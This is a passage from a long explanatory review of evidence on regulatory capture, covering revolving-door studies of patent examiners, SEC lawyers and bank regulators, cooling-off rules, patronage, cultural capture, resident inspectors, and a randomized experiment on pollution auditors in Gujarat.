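The main weakness is that citations are only a rough measure of whether a patent deserved to issue. The study also doesn't show whether the revolving door is harmful on balance. Examiners who left granted patents that received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, excluding patents the leavers granted to future or possible employers. Such an examiner may do better work in general but favour a few firms, and a study that only compares the average toughness of leavers and stayers could miss the favouritism.

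### SEC lawyers and bank regulators

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, made a comparison of that kind. They identified 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation brought by the SEC, the US securities regulator, between 1990 and 2007, and traced what each lawyer did next. About 31% left for private law firms, 11% went to other employers and the rest were still at the SEC in 2011. Because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement, which can be harsh or generous, the researchers didn't use winning as a measure of toughness. They looked instead at the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

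Lawyers who left for law firms were no more lenient than the others on any of these measures, and in cases with some damages they collected more. The differences were clearest among lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile on a measure of this specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive, though the last result narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. Since specialist defence firms have the most to gain from a sympathetic lawyer at the SEC, deHaan and colleagues take this as support for the human-capital hypothesis.

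A skilled lawyer might win tougher outcomes and also get a better job, without having worked harder to get it. The researchers controlled for attendance at an elite law school and for experience at the SEC. They also argued that if ability explained the pattern, it would have appeared among all the lawyers who left. That argument isn't decisive, because the most able presumably go to specialist firms. There were also some signs of favours. On some measures, lawyers who later joined specialist firms were weaker enforcers if they had worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff.

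Much of the difference between the two studies may arise because officials gain from displaying skill only where a future employer can recognise it. Opposing counsel can see how an SEC lawyer litigates, and a court record preserves the result, but hardly anyone except the applicant notices a strict patent examiner. The studies also differ in design. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested how examiners treated the particular firms that hired them, whereas the SEC study's main results concern how tough each lawyer was with whichever company was the defendant. A lawyer could be tough in nearly every case and still go easy in one. Earlier research reported by deHaan and colleagues found a similar pattern among credit rating analysts who join companies they have rated, who tend to be tough raters except in the last year before they leave.

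In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on ordinary SEC staff inconclusive and turned to the agency's senior leaders instead. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) summarises the worry about division heads as one of cultural bias. A test of damages in individual cases would probably miss this bias, because a division head influences which kinds of case the agency pursues.

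The best-known evidence for banks comes from Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014). *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* uses the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former US bank regulators. Cochrane (2014), an economist who commented on the paper, noted that about a tenth of them moved between regulator and industry each year. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left in periods of intense enforcement, and that even more people joined. They concluded that this pattern fits a "schooling" explanation, in which banks value the experience regulators gain during a crackdown, better than a quid pro quo. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, one would expect most departures when enforcement was light.

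This study of bank regulators is weaker evidence than the SEC study because it compares states and periods and has no data on regulators' decisions about individual banks. Banks under heavy enforcement also have more reason to hire people with friends at the agency, so capture could produce the same flow of hires. People who post their CVs online may differ from those who don't.

According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88% of people who entered bank regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64% of those who entered in 2008, and the most educated left soonest. Seru therefore argued against simply banning moves between regulators and banks. PBS presented this view alongside that of Sheila Bair, a former head of the US agency that insures bank deposits, who had called for a lifetime ban on regulators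 working for institutions they had regulated. Bair's ban would remove the motive to please a particular bank, but it would make regulators even harder to recruit and would do nothing about those who arrive from industry already sympathetic to it. The evidence on regulators who come from industry is mixed. The SEC study found no difference in the results of lawyers who had come from private firms, though in a smaller sample of 195 pairings of lawyer and case. Research described in Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* found that regulators did favour a former employer, but that this faded with time.

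### Cooling-off rules

Governments mostly try to limit the revolving door between agencies and industry rather than ban it. US federal law generally leaves officials free to take jobs in industry, with narrow exceptions for procurement officials and bank examiners, but restricts them from representing their new employer before the government (Maskell, 2014, *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws for Federal Personnel*). Former officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, and for two years they may not do so on matters that were under their responsibility in their last year. Senior officials are also barred for one year from contacting their old agency on a client's behalf about any matter.

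Post-employment rules leave former officials considerable freedom. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), pointed out that when Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former enforcement director, joined Kirkland & Ellis, the one-year ban stopped him from appearing before the agency but not from advising colleagues who could. In July 2026, Shaw (2026) reported on the news site Sludge that a gas company less than five months old was paying $380,000 a quarter for a lobbyist who had run oil and gas leasing policy at the Interior Department until that spring. President Trump had declined to issue an ethics pledge, so only the ordinary rules applied to his appointees.

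The one-year ban lets researchers estimate how much officials value outside jobs while they are still in office. It applies once base pay reaches 86.5% of a fixed rate on the federal executive pay scale. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses payroll records for the whole federal civilian workforce from 2004 to 2021, nearly 22 million employee-years. If officials did not care about the ban, the number of people at each salary should change smoothly across the threshold, after adjusting for clusters at the top of pay grades. In 35 of the 151 agencies that could be tested, more people than expected earned just under the threshold and fewer than expected earned just over it. In those agencies, an official at the margin gave up about $11,000 a year to stay below it.

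Their model explains what determines this sacrifice. In its simplest version, the largest share of threshold pay that an official will give up is

λθτ/(r − μ),

where λ is the yearly chance of an outside offer, θ is the value of private pay relative to government pay, τ is the fraction of private earnings that the ban destroys, r is the discount rate and μ is the growth rate of earnings. With invented figures of λ = 0.1, θ = 1.5, τ = 0.05 and r − μ = 0.05, the result is 0.15, so the official would forgo up to 15% of pay. A ban twice as costly would double the sacrifice. A stricter ban with the same kind of threshold therefore leads more people to avoid it.

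The most convincing check involves the SEC, whose staff were exempt from the ban until April 2014. Salaries there clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. Clustering also rose by 6 to 10 percentage points in agencies that had to write new financial rules after the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which made their staff's knowledge more valuable. Staff who stayed below the threshold had on average received larger raises and more promotions than their peers, so they weren't poor performers. But staff near the threshold were 18 percentage points less likely to be promoted in a year when they stopped just short of it than in a year when they crossed it.

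Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 31% of officials in the 35 agencies respond in this way. They base the estimate on how many fewer people than expected have salaries just above the threshold, so it applies to senior staff near the threshold rather than to whole agencies. Of the 2.6 million employees they could track individually across government, about 1% ever had a salary in the $5,000 range just below the threshold.

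The evidence that these officials are also lenient is weaker. The 35 agencies imposed 51% fewer paperwork regulations than the others, with lighter burdens, and the researchers read this as capture. But agencies differ in many ways besides their staff's job prospects. NASA and the National Institutes of Health are among the 35, and neither exists mainly to regulate industry. The researchers controlled for features such as agency power and expected private pay, but they acknowledge that whatever drives clustering may itself reduce the burden. They also measured the rules that agencies write, so the result doesn't show whether anyone inspected a firm less strictly.

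The researchers used the same model to estimate what would happen without the one-year ban. Leniency would rise by 1.3%, saving firms $457 million a year in compliance costs, and recruitment to government would rise by 0.1%. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* gives figures from another version of the paper, in which leniency rises by almost 3% and the saving is about $340 million. The size of the difference is a reason not to rely on these figures. In both versions, however, the ban has a tiny effect on recruitment, which is some evidence against the concern that it deters talented people. The researchers did not observe anything close to a lifetime ban.

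Congressional staff also keep their pay below a threshold that triggers lobbying restrictions, according to PoliSciData's summary of a 2025 article by Elisa Wirsching. Defining the restricted group by what people decided instead of what they earned could address this, but for inspectors and examiners it soon becomes a very wide ban, because a few years in the job may bring them into contact with most of the firms that would hire them. Tabakovic and Wollmann present the strongest evidence for capture here but decline to recommend any restriction based on it.

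### Appointments as favours

Patronage can damage enforcement by filling posts with less able people or by giving able people a reason not to do their jobs. Competitive examinations would address poor selection, while able officials who depend on a patron for their posts need protection from dismissal and transfer.

The clearest evidence of poor selection comes from Brazil. *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations* (Colonnelli, Prem and Teso, 2020) used records of all the country's public employees from 1997 to 2014 to study the effects of close elections. Supporters of a party that narrowly won should closely resemble supporters of one that narrowly lost, so a gap in public jobs after the vote is very likely an effect of the victory. The sample included more than a million campaign donors and a similar number of candidates, according to Figueiredo (2022), in *Can the selection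 of public servants be linked to a form of reward for party supporters*. Connections to the winners strongly influenced who got public jobs, both in offices and in front-line services, and political considerations brought in less competent people. This doesn't establish that the people hired enforced rules less strictly. A less able inspector may miss violations or may be unreasonably harsh, and we can't tell which from a study of hiring.

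In *The Costs of Patronage*, Xu (2018) examined the incentives of serving officials by combining personnel and public finance records for British colonial governors from 1854 to 1966. Governors with social ties to the minister in London were promoted to better-paid colonies more often, granted more tax exemptions, raised less revenue and invested less. Xu explained in a 2017 draft that these effects could be separated from poor selection because the minister changed from time to time, so the same governor could be well connected one year and not the next. The gaps between connected and unconnected governors disappeared once patronage appointments ended.

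Tax exemptions resemble lenient enforcement because they spare someone a general obligation. But revenue is an awkward measure of good government in a colony, where the people who paid had no say in the taxes, and a governor who collected less may not have served them worse. Patronage also ended in a single reform, which could have coincided with other changes in the empire. Xu (2019), in *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity*, later found that countries that had more patronage governors still have less capacity to raise taxes. Formal abolition may not reach every office. Brufal (2025), in *Resisting Reform*, hypothesizes that after Britain ordered merit-based hiring in 1870, powerful departments could keep their old hiring practices while weaker ones had to comply.

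Politicians can use transfers to control officials they can't hire or fire. In India, a politician can't recruit, dismiss or demote officers of the Indian Administrative Service, the senior civil service, or change their pay (Dongre 2010), but can transfer them. Using career records, Iyer and Mani (2012) found in *Traveling Agents* that politicians control these officers by frequently moving them between more and less important posts, and that highly skilled officers face fewer politically motivated transfers. Their earlier paper, *Is There a Political Cycle in Bureaucrat Assignments?* (2007), found that transfers rise in election years, mostly because incoming governments reshuffle officials after the vote. The practice continues. The state of Rajasthan transferred 62 officers in June 2025 alone, including 11 heads of district administrations, according to CUTS's *Governance Shuffle*.

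A transfer isn't proof of interference, because a new government may have good reasons to move people. The records may also understate political pressure. An official who drops a case after being warned of a remote posting isn't transferred, so their record looks the same as that of an official who faced no pressure.

None of this measures harm to the people enforcement protects. The closest evidence comes from Chinese companies. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had held a high-level government post. From 2008 to 2013, NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* reports, connected companies had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees and unconnected ones had 0.024. For a company with 10,000 workers, that is about one death every 14 months compared with one every four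 years. In the researchers' preferred comparison, the rate at connected companies was two to three times as high, rather than the 3.5 times in the raw figures.

Connections seem to lead to weak enforcement before accidents rather than protection after them. Connected companies had few safety inspections, if any. After a fatal accident, their share prices fell and their well-connected executives tended to leave, so the connections evidently no longer protected them. The link between connections and deaths was weaker where officials' promotion depended on meeting safety targets, which suggests changing officials' career incentives rather than restricting whom companies hire.

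Companies in dangerous industries may have more reason to hire former officials, which could explain some of the gap. Fisman and Wang call their results suggestive. Still, dangerous work alone does not easily explain both the missing inspections and the effect of promotion targets. Incompetent inspectors do not easily explain them either, since the same inspectorates presumably covered unconnected firms too.

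### Motives and cases never opened

Career records show an official's decisions and later jobs, but not why the official made those decisions. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that an explicit deal, a tacit understanding and a social norm against annoying a likely employer would all produce the same pattern in their data. Any of the three could lead to an undeserved patent, but only an explicit deal would leave much evidence for investigators.

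Career records also identify only the officials who got an industry job. An official who goes easy on a firm for years but never receives an offer counts as a stayer, part of the group researchers use as the honest benchmark. If the hope of a job made every official more lenient by the same amount, comparing leavers with stayers would show no effect. Clustering below the salary threshold avoids this problem, but shows only that officials want to remain able to take industry jobs.

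A list of job moves shows even less when there are no decisions to compare. In September 2026 the Revolving Door Project (2026), an advocacy group, counted more than 100 senior Biden administration staff who had gone on to companies in the AI industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The list can show where the industry looks for political experience, but not whether any of these people favoured the companies while in office, and many of them may never have made a decision about those companies.

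The most serious gap is in what agencies record. The SEC doesn't publish the names of companies that it investigates but decides not to charge, and its records of administrative cases didn't identify the lawyers, so deHaan and colleagues could study only civil cases that had reached a court. Their sample therefore excluded any inquiry that the SEC dropped, such as the one into Deutsche Bank. They tried an indirect test. They reasoned that lawyers have less freedom to drop a case that the press is watching, so favours in such cases should show up as milder charges. They found no such pattern, but the test depends heavily on that reasoning. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at POGO, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation.

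## Inspectors stationed in or close to the firms they watch

An inspector who has no wish to work in the industry may still go easy on a firm after seeing its staff every day for years. Career records miss this because the inspector takes no payment and doesn't change jobs. Yet regulators have good reasons to want inspectors that close. An inspector who works at a site all year learns which pump always leaks and which technician will talk, while a visiting inspector sees the site on one day, usually one the firm has prepared for. Reiss argues that firms hold information nobody else has and share it more readily with a regulator they get on with.

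The drawback of stationing inspectors close to a firm is that most of what they know then comes from the firm. In April 2011 a Southwest Airlines jet lost a strip of its skin about five feet long in flight and made an emergency landing. Accident investigators found no sign of wrongdoing, although the airline's missed safety checks had come to light four years earlier and the accident looked like another result of its closeness to the FAA. The airline, the manufacturer and the FAA had all believed that this part of the plane couldn't fail in that way, so none of them had checked it. Reiss treats it as an honest mistake, and the FAA's quick order for new inspections supports that. But an inspector who learns from the firm where to look will tend to miss what the firm misses, even if the two are on bad terms.

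### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes three ways in which an industry can influence officials without offering them anything.

Officials are more likely to accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, an effect Kwak calls identity. In experiments that sorted people into groups on trivial grounds, participants gave more money to members of their own group and were less inclined to punish them. An inspector influenced in this way would accept the firm's figures without checking them and treat a violation as an honest mistake. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff setting up a new federal consumer bureau. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for a visitor. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and named the bank regulator that kept a team on site.

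Officials also defer to people of higher status. In one experiment, players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators had to decide whether banks could use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. Officials who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between an old rule known to be crude and a new method endorsed by famous economists. An inspector in this position stops asking questions that might sound ignorant, so leniency is likely to be greatest on technical matters.

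Relationships, the third influence, can affect even an inspector who disagrees with the firm, because it is harder to write up someone you will have to face tomorrow. A study of supermarket cashiers found that they worked faster when productive colleagues sat behind them and could see them, but only if their shifts overlapped a good deal. An inspector who wants a quiet working life might soften the wording of a finding, or raise it in conversation and leave it out of the report. At the Louisiana office of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling, one employee said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and that some had been friends with the people there all their lives.

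These influences often occur together, but moving an inspector to another site would affect them differently. It would break up friendships but do little about identity, since someone who feels like a banker at one bank will probably feel like one at the next. It would do nothing about status, which can sway a newcomer on the first day.

Kwak accepts that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people hold beliefs for many reasons at once. For example, the officials who loosened bank rules before 2008 may have found the economic arguments convincing. Kwak (2016) conceded this again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, in response to readers who liked the idea but asked how anyone could show that it happened. Researchers also don't yet agree on what to look for. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 works, counted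 seven descriptions of the phenomenon and ten proposed mechanisms.

Kwak's best argument for taking cultural capture seriously is that it may be harder to undo than bribery. An official who sides with a firm for money would switch sides for a better offer, but one who identifies with the firm would not, and may not be able to say where their views came from. Kwak also expects firms to rely more on cultural capture as the law closes off bribes and gifts.

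### What nursing-home inspectors believed and what they did

Among the Australian nursing-home inspectors, Makkai and Braithwaite found that the three attitudes described earlier were separate and had different origins, which suggests that closeness doesn't produce a general loyalty to the industry. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Hoping to move to a job in the industry predicted whether inspectors identified with it or sympathised with homes' problems, but having come from the industry didn't. A ban on recruiting former managers would therefore address only the lack of toughness.

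None of these attitudes explained much about how toughly inspectors enforced the standards. Later researchers have cited the study for its finding that inspectors who identified with the industry gave homes better compliance ratings. Both findings can be true if the effect was small, but the study only weakly supports the idea that an inspector's sympathies determine the report.

Makkai and Braithwaite also saw capture as a product of the situation rather than a lasting character trait. They concluded that the situation should be changed, and considered restrictions on the revolving door a flawed policy. Tougher inspectors were more likely than softer ones to leave the agency, so an inspectorate can grow more lenient even if no inspector changes. A simple comparison of long-serving staff with new recruits would therefore exaggerate the effect of long contact with firms.

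### Fewer return visits and larger teams offshore

Offshore platforms in the Gulf of Mexico provide a more direct test of whether familiarity affects enforcement. The law requires an inspection of every platform at least once a year, and in 2011 about 55 inspectors covered more than 3,000 platforms by helicopter. Inspectors can issue a warning, shut down a piece of equipment or stop all production, which can cost a large platform more than $900,000 a day. Platform staff have pleaded with them, citing lost bonuses and sick wives. One inspector landed to find that the company had flown in his brother to act as its compliance officer, and he refused to inspect the platform while his brother was there.

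In October 2003 the regulator closed its office in Corpus Christi, Texas, and merged the work into the Lake Jackson district. The combined staff had more platforms to cover, so each inspector returned to the same one less often. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, compared the merged area with the rest of the Gulf, using 21,689 inspections from 2000 to 2006. The average number of visits an inspector had made to the same platform in the previous five years fell by 0.88 relative to other districts. Equipment shutdowns rose by 0.23 per inspection, against an overall average of 0.37. Before the merger, inspectors in this area had returned to the same platforms more often than inspectors elsewhere and, allowing for differences between platforms, had ordered about 0.2 fewer equipment shutdowns per inspection.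 The gap in shutdowns disappeared after the merger.

Familiarity could have had the opposite effect, because an inspector who knows a platform's history should find its faults more easily. If familiarity helped with detection, reluctance to punish seems to have outweighed it. But warnings and complete shutdowns didn't change significantly, and the evidence comes from a single office closure. The figures would look much the same if the Lake Jackson inspectors were stricter than those from Corpus Christi. The 2015 revision of the paper, *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, concentrates on team size and no longer features the familiarity result in its title or abstract.

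Agencies often send inspectors in teams to make corruption harder. It is hard to tell whether this works, because agencies send more inspectors to sites they expect to be bad. On these platforms, for example, accidents and spills within a year were about twice as common after visits by three inspectors as after visits by one. Muehlenbachs and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences in team size caused by the weather. The merged district was so large that high winds often closed only part of it, and inspectors due to fly to the closed part joined colleagues going elsewhere, so some platforms got a bigger team for reasons unrelated to their condition.

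Across 2,008 inspections, each extra inspector added about 0.25 complete shutdowns per inspection, against an average of 0.034. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.48, so its direction is more reliable than its size. The increases in warnings and equipment shutdowns were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If an extra inspector only helped the team find more faults, one might expect more sanctions of every kind. The increase in complete shutdowns, the harshest sanction, suggests that inspectors are also bolder when they work with others, though a larger team may simply find worse faults.

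The evidence is much weaker for pairs, the cheapest kind of team. In a comparison that did not use the weather, two inspectors imposed no clearly different sanctions from one, and sanctions increased when there was a third. The 2015 paper suggests that a regulator could get more severe sanctions by making fewer visits with more people, but the annual requirement limits how many visits it could cut. The study also couldn't show that larger teams made platforms safer. Spills, injuries and other incidents did not fall significantly over the following year, but they are so rare that the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

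### Two agencies at the same bank

State and federal regulators take turns examining American banks that have a state charter, on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how two agencies rated the same bank under the same rules. Since neither the bank nor the agencies could choose whose turn it was, the gap in ratings can't be due to one agency having worse banks. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with assets under $10 billion from 1996 to 2010, each examined every 12 or 18 months.

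Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Under federal examiners, banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower profits. Banks failed more often in states with more lenient examiners, and in a later version of the paper, a state's leniency towards a particular bank predicted severe trouble at that bank. This makes it more likely that the state ratings were too lenient, rather than the federal ratings too harsh.

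In the 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that industry capture and the characteristics of supervisory staff could account for some of the differences between states. In the 2013 version, they instead attributed the leniency to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money, and found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the revolving door. Concern for the local economy isn't necessarily capture. A state official may go easy on a bank because a town depends on its loans, and may regard that as part of the job. In practice, this may be hard to distinguish from identifying with local bankers.

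A second agency can expose leniency whatever the cause. It also leaves the first agency's knowledge of the bank intact, whereas rotating individual inspectors loses some of it. The drawbacks are that it requires a second set of examiners and, as the 2012 version noted, that banks keep adjusting their operations to suit whichever regulator is in charge. The arrangement depends on the law assigning the agency. Banks could once shop for a regulator as companies shop for an auditor, and Kwak observes that one federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, seems to have tried to attract fee-paying banks by promising light treatment.

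### Examiners inside the largest banks

Teams of federal examiners have worked year-round at the largest American banks. After the 2008 crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people at the New York Fed, and his 2009 report described staff who deferred to banks, sought consensus and were afraid to speak up. One interviewee said he had seen capture set in within three weeks.

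Three weeks is hardly long enough to make friends, so if the interviewee was right, newcomers were probably picking up the habits of the team they joined. Moving individuals every few years would then do little good, because each newcomer would learn from those who stayed. Beim recommended hiring examiners who were willing to challenge the banks and encouraging them to do so. His evidence was what staff said about their own workplace after the financial crisis, which is a good guide to office culture but can't show how many problems an independent team would have caught.

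In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and stationed her at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. She said her superiors pressed her to change the finding. They dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in September 2014. In one, the head of the Fed's team at Goldman calls a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander "legal but shady". The team then discusses how hard to press the bank, and handles the matter cautiously.

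The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had fired Segarra because of her performance. A court threw out her lawsuit, ruling that the Fed's guidance wasn't a law or regulation, so it never decided whether she was right about Goldman. The recordings are good evidence of the examiners' tone with the bank and with one another, but weaker evidence that the Fed let a serious breach go, since they come from one employee in a dispute with her managers and cover one bank. At a Senate hearing that November, Dudley compared a bank supervisor to a fire warden rather than a police officer on the beat. On that view, much of what Segarra recorded was ordinary work.

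The Federal Reserve Board in Washington later took more control over supervising the largest banks, which gives decisions to people who don't meet the banks' staff every day. A regulator can also move its examiners to its own offices. The pandemic had a similar effect in 2020, when American bank examiners worked remotely. Examiners who work off-site have less contact with the bank's staff and can still read its documents, but they lose the conversations and chance observations that justified a resident team.

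### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at power plants since 1978 and now has at least two at each site. They can walk through the plant at any hour, and they watch maintenance, tests and the control room directly. Each may stay at one site for at most seven years. They report to a regional office, which also sends specialists to do separate inspections. Commission rules bar inspectors, their spouses and their young children from holding shares in companies on a list of nuclear firms.

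These precautions limit friendships and financial interests, but they can't guarantee that inspectors will notice a problem or that the agency will act on it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

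Several months earlier, NRC staff worried about cracked nozzles had prepared an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency then allowed it to run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the decision, a finding the commission's chairman disputed. If the inspector general was right, the leniency that mattered most came from headquarters, where nobody had lived beside the plant and no tour limit applied. A separate reporting line takes decisions away from people with friends on site, but gives them to people who may be under other pressures and who know less about the plant.

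### How long an inspector should stay

Every American nuclear plant has resident inspectors, so there are no plants without them for comparison, and the seven-year limit on inspectors' tours rests mostly on judgement. Suppose, using invented figures, that an inspector in the first year notices 40% of the faults at a site and reports 95% of those, so that 38% of all faults are reported. By the fourth year the inspector notices 75% and reports 85% of those, which makes 64%. By the eighth the inspector notices 85% but reports only 60% of those, which makes 51%. A tour limit helps only if inspectors' candour declines faster than their knowledge grows. At a site that takes five years to understand, a three-year limit would remove every inspector too early.

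The offshore study suggests that for inspectors who visit about once a year, the loss of candour can be the larger effect. Nobody appears to have measured how either effect changes over time for inspectors stationed at a site. Overlapping tours make rotation less disruptive, because a second resident inspector remembers what the departing one knew. But the inspector who stays also passes on the team's habits, which was the problem at the New York Fed.

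These safeguards do little about status. At a firm whose staff know far more than any overseer, such as a large bank or an AI company with embedded evaluators, a new inspector may be more easily impressed than a long-serving one. Kwak suggests review by outside academics and an official devil's advocate inside the agency, but doesn't expect outside criticism to be enough. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, a leading finance scholar, said at the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that the loosening of financial rules was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and Federal Reserve policy did not change.

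## Controlled experiments on auditors and inspectors

In the offshore study, researchers relied on chance events, comparing what followed when an office closed and high winds kept inspectors out of half a district. In a controlled experiment, researchers decide by lottery which plants or officials come under new rules, so the rules are probably the cause of any later difference between the groups. Regulators seldom agree to such experiments, but the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, agreed to two at once. One changed how plants got their auditors, and the other changed how often the regulator's own staff inspected plants.

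### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat, India, sued the state for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, and the Gujarat High Court ordered highly polluting plants to undergo a private audit every year, on top of inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. This history comes from *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the later experiment. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

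The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. An audit team needed four members with relevant science or engineering degrees and had to renew its certification with the board every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep a client for at most three consecutive years. The board could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports and void that auditor's other reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

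None of this changed who picked the auditor or who paid. Auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013) that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300 at the time). Plants that disclosed a price had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, with three trips and laboratory analysis of every sample, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

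Everyone involved knew that the system worked badly. The board's staff thought the readings too unreliable to act on and reviewed the reports only briefly. Plant owners then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board did nothing with them. The court refused, and according to the Indian legal site TaxGuru, it told the board to make sure that the data did not "collect dust in the archives".

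### Four changes at 233 plants

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Nearly all were small or medium-sized textile plants. Researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

At the 233 plants, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the measurements and left a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. These backchecks were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit. Auditors knew that a fifth of their readings would be rechecked, but not which ones. The colleges audited only a dirtier class of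 plant, so they did not compete for work with the auditors they checked.

In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant p, they calculated

Δp = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings.

For each pollutant p, the researchers calculated Δp by subtracting the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading and dividing by the standard deviation of readings across plants, which put every pollutant on the same scale. An auditor's score was the mean of two averages, one of Δp over the water measures and one over the air measures. A score of zero means the auditor's readings matched the backchecks on average, and a score of −0.3 means the auditor understated pollution by an average of 0.3 standard deviations. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate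 quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### What auditors reported and what plants emitted

Late in the second year, the researchers also had the colleges backcheck a sample of plants that still chose their own auditors. The backchecks found 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%. So the auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as compliant.

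The false readings clustered just below the limit. For particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while backchecks found only 19% in that range. Auditors passed 93% of plants on this pollutant, but the backchecks found 59% over the limit. If plants had been saving money by cleaning up just enough to pass, the backchecks would have clustered there too. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Duflo and colleagues suggest this is because auditors can write down a figure slightly under the limit without measuring anything, whereas documenting a really low one requires a measurement.

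Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors had understated pollution levels by 0.30 standard deviations under the old rules, and this gap shrank by roughly 70%. Auditors at the 233 plants still misreported some results, placing 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

About six months after the last audits, surveyors took nearly 3,000 samples from 408 plants, including plants that had filed no audit. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Almost all of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The researchers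 had reason to leave those readings uncapped, because the plants had long records of violations and their other samples were also dirty, but roughly 0.1 to 0.2 is a fairer summary than 0.21 alone.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, even though average emissions fell. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than one in ten cases where its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where they found a plant at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore exposed mainly the dirtiest plants to punishment, and those plants cut their emissions but stayed above the limit.

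A tentative estimate puts the reform's cost at about $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. Most of that benefit depends on a borrowed figure for the harm from pollution, which Duflo and colleagues concede may be wrong for Gujarat.

### The same audit firm under two sets of rules

The plants were randomly assigned, but the audit firms volunteered for the new scheme, so perhaps only honest firms joined. However, some firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, 9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. These firms had some clients who had chosen them and could dismiss them, and others who had no say.

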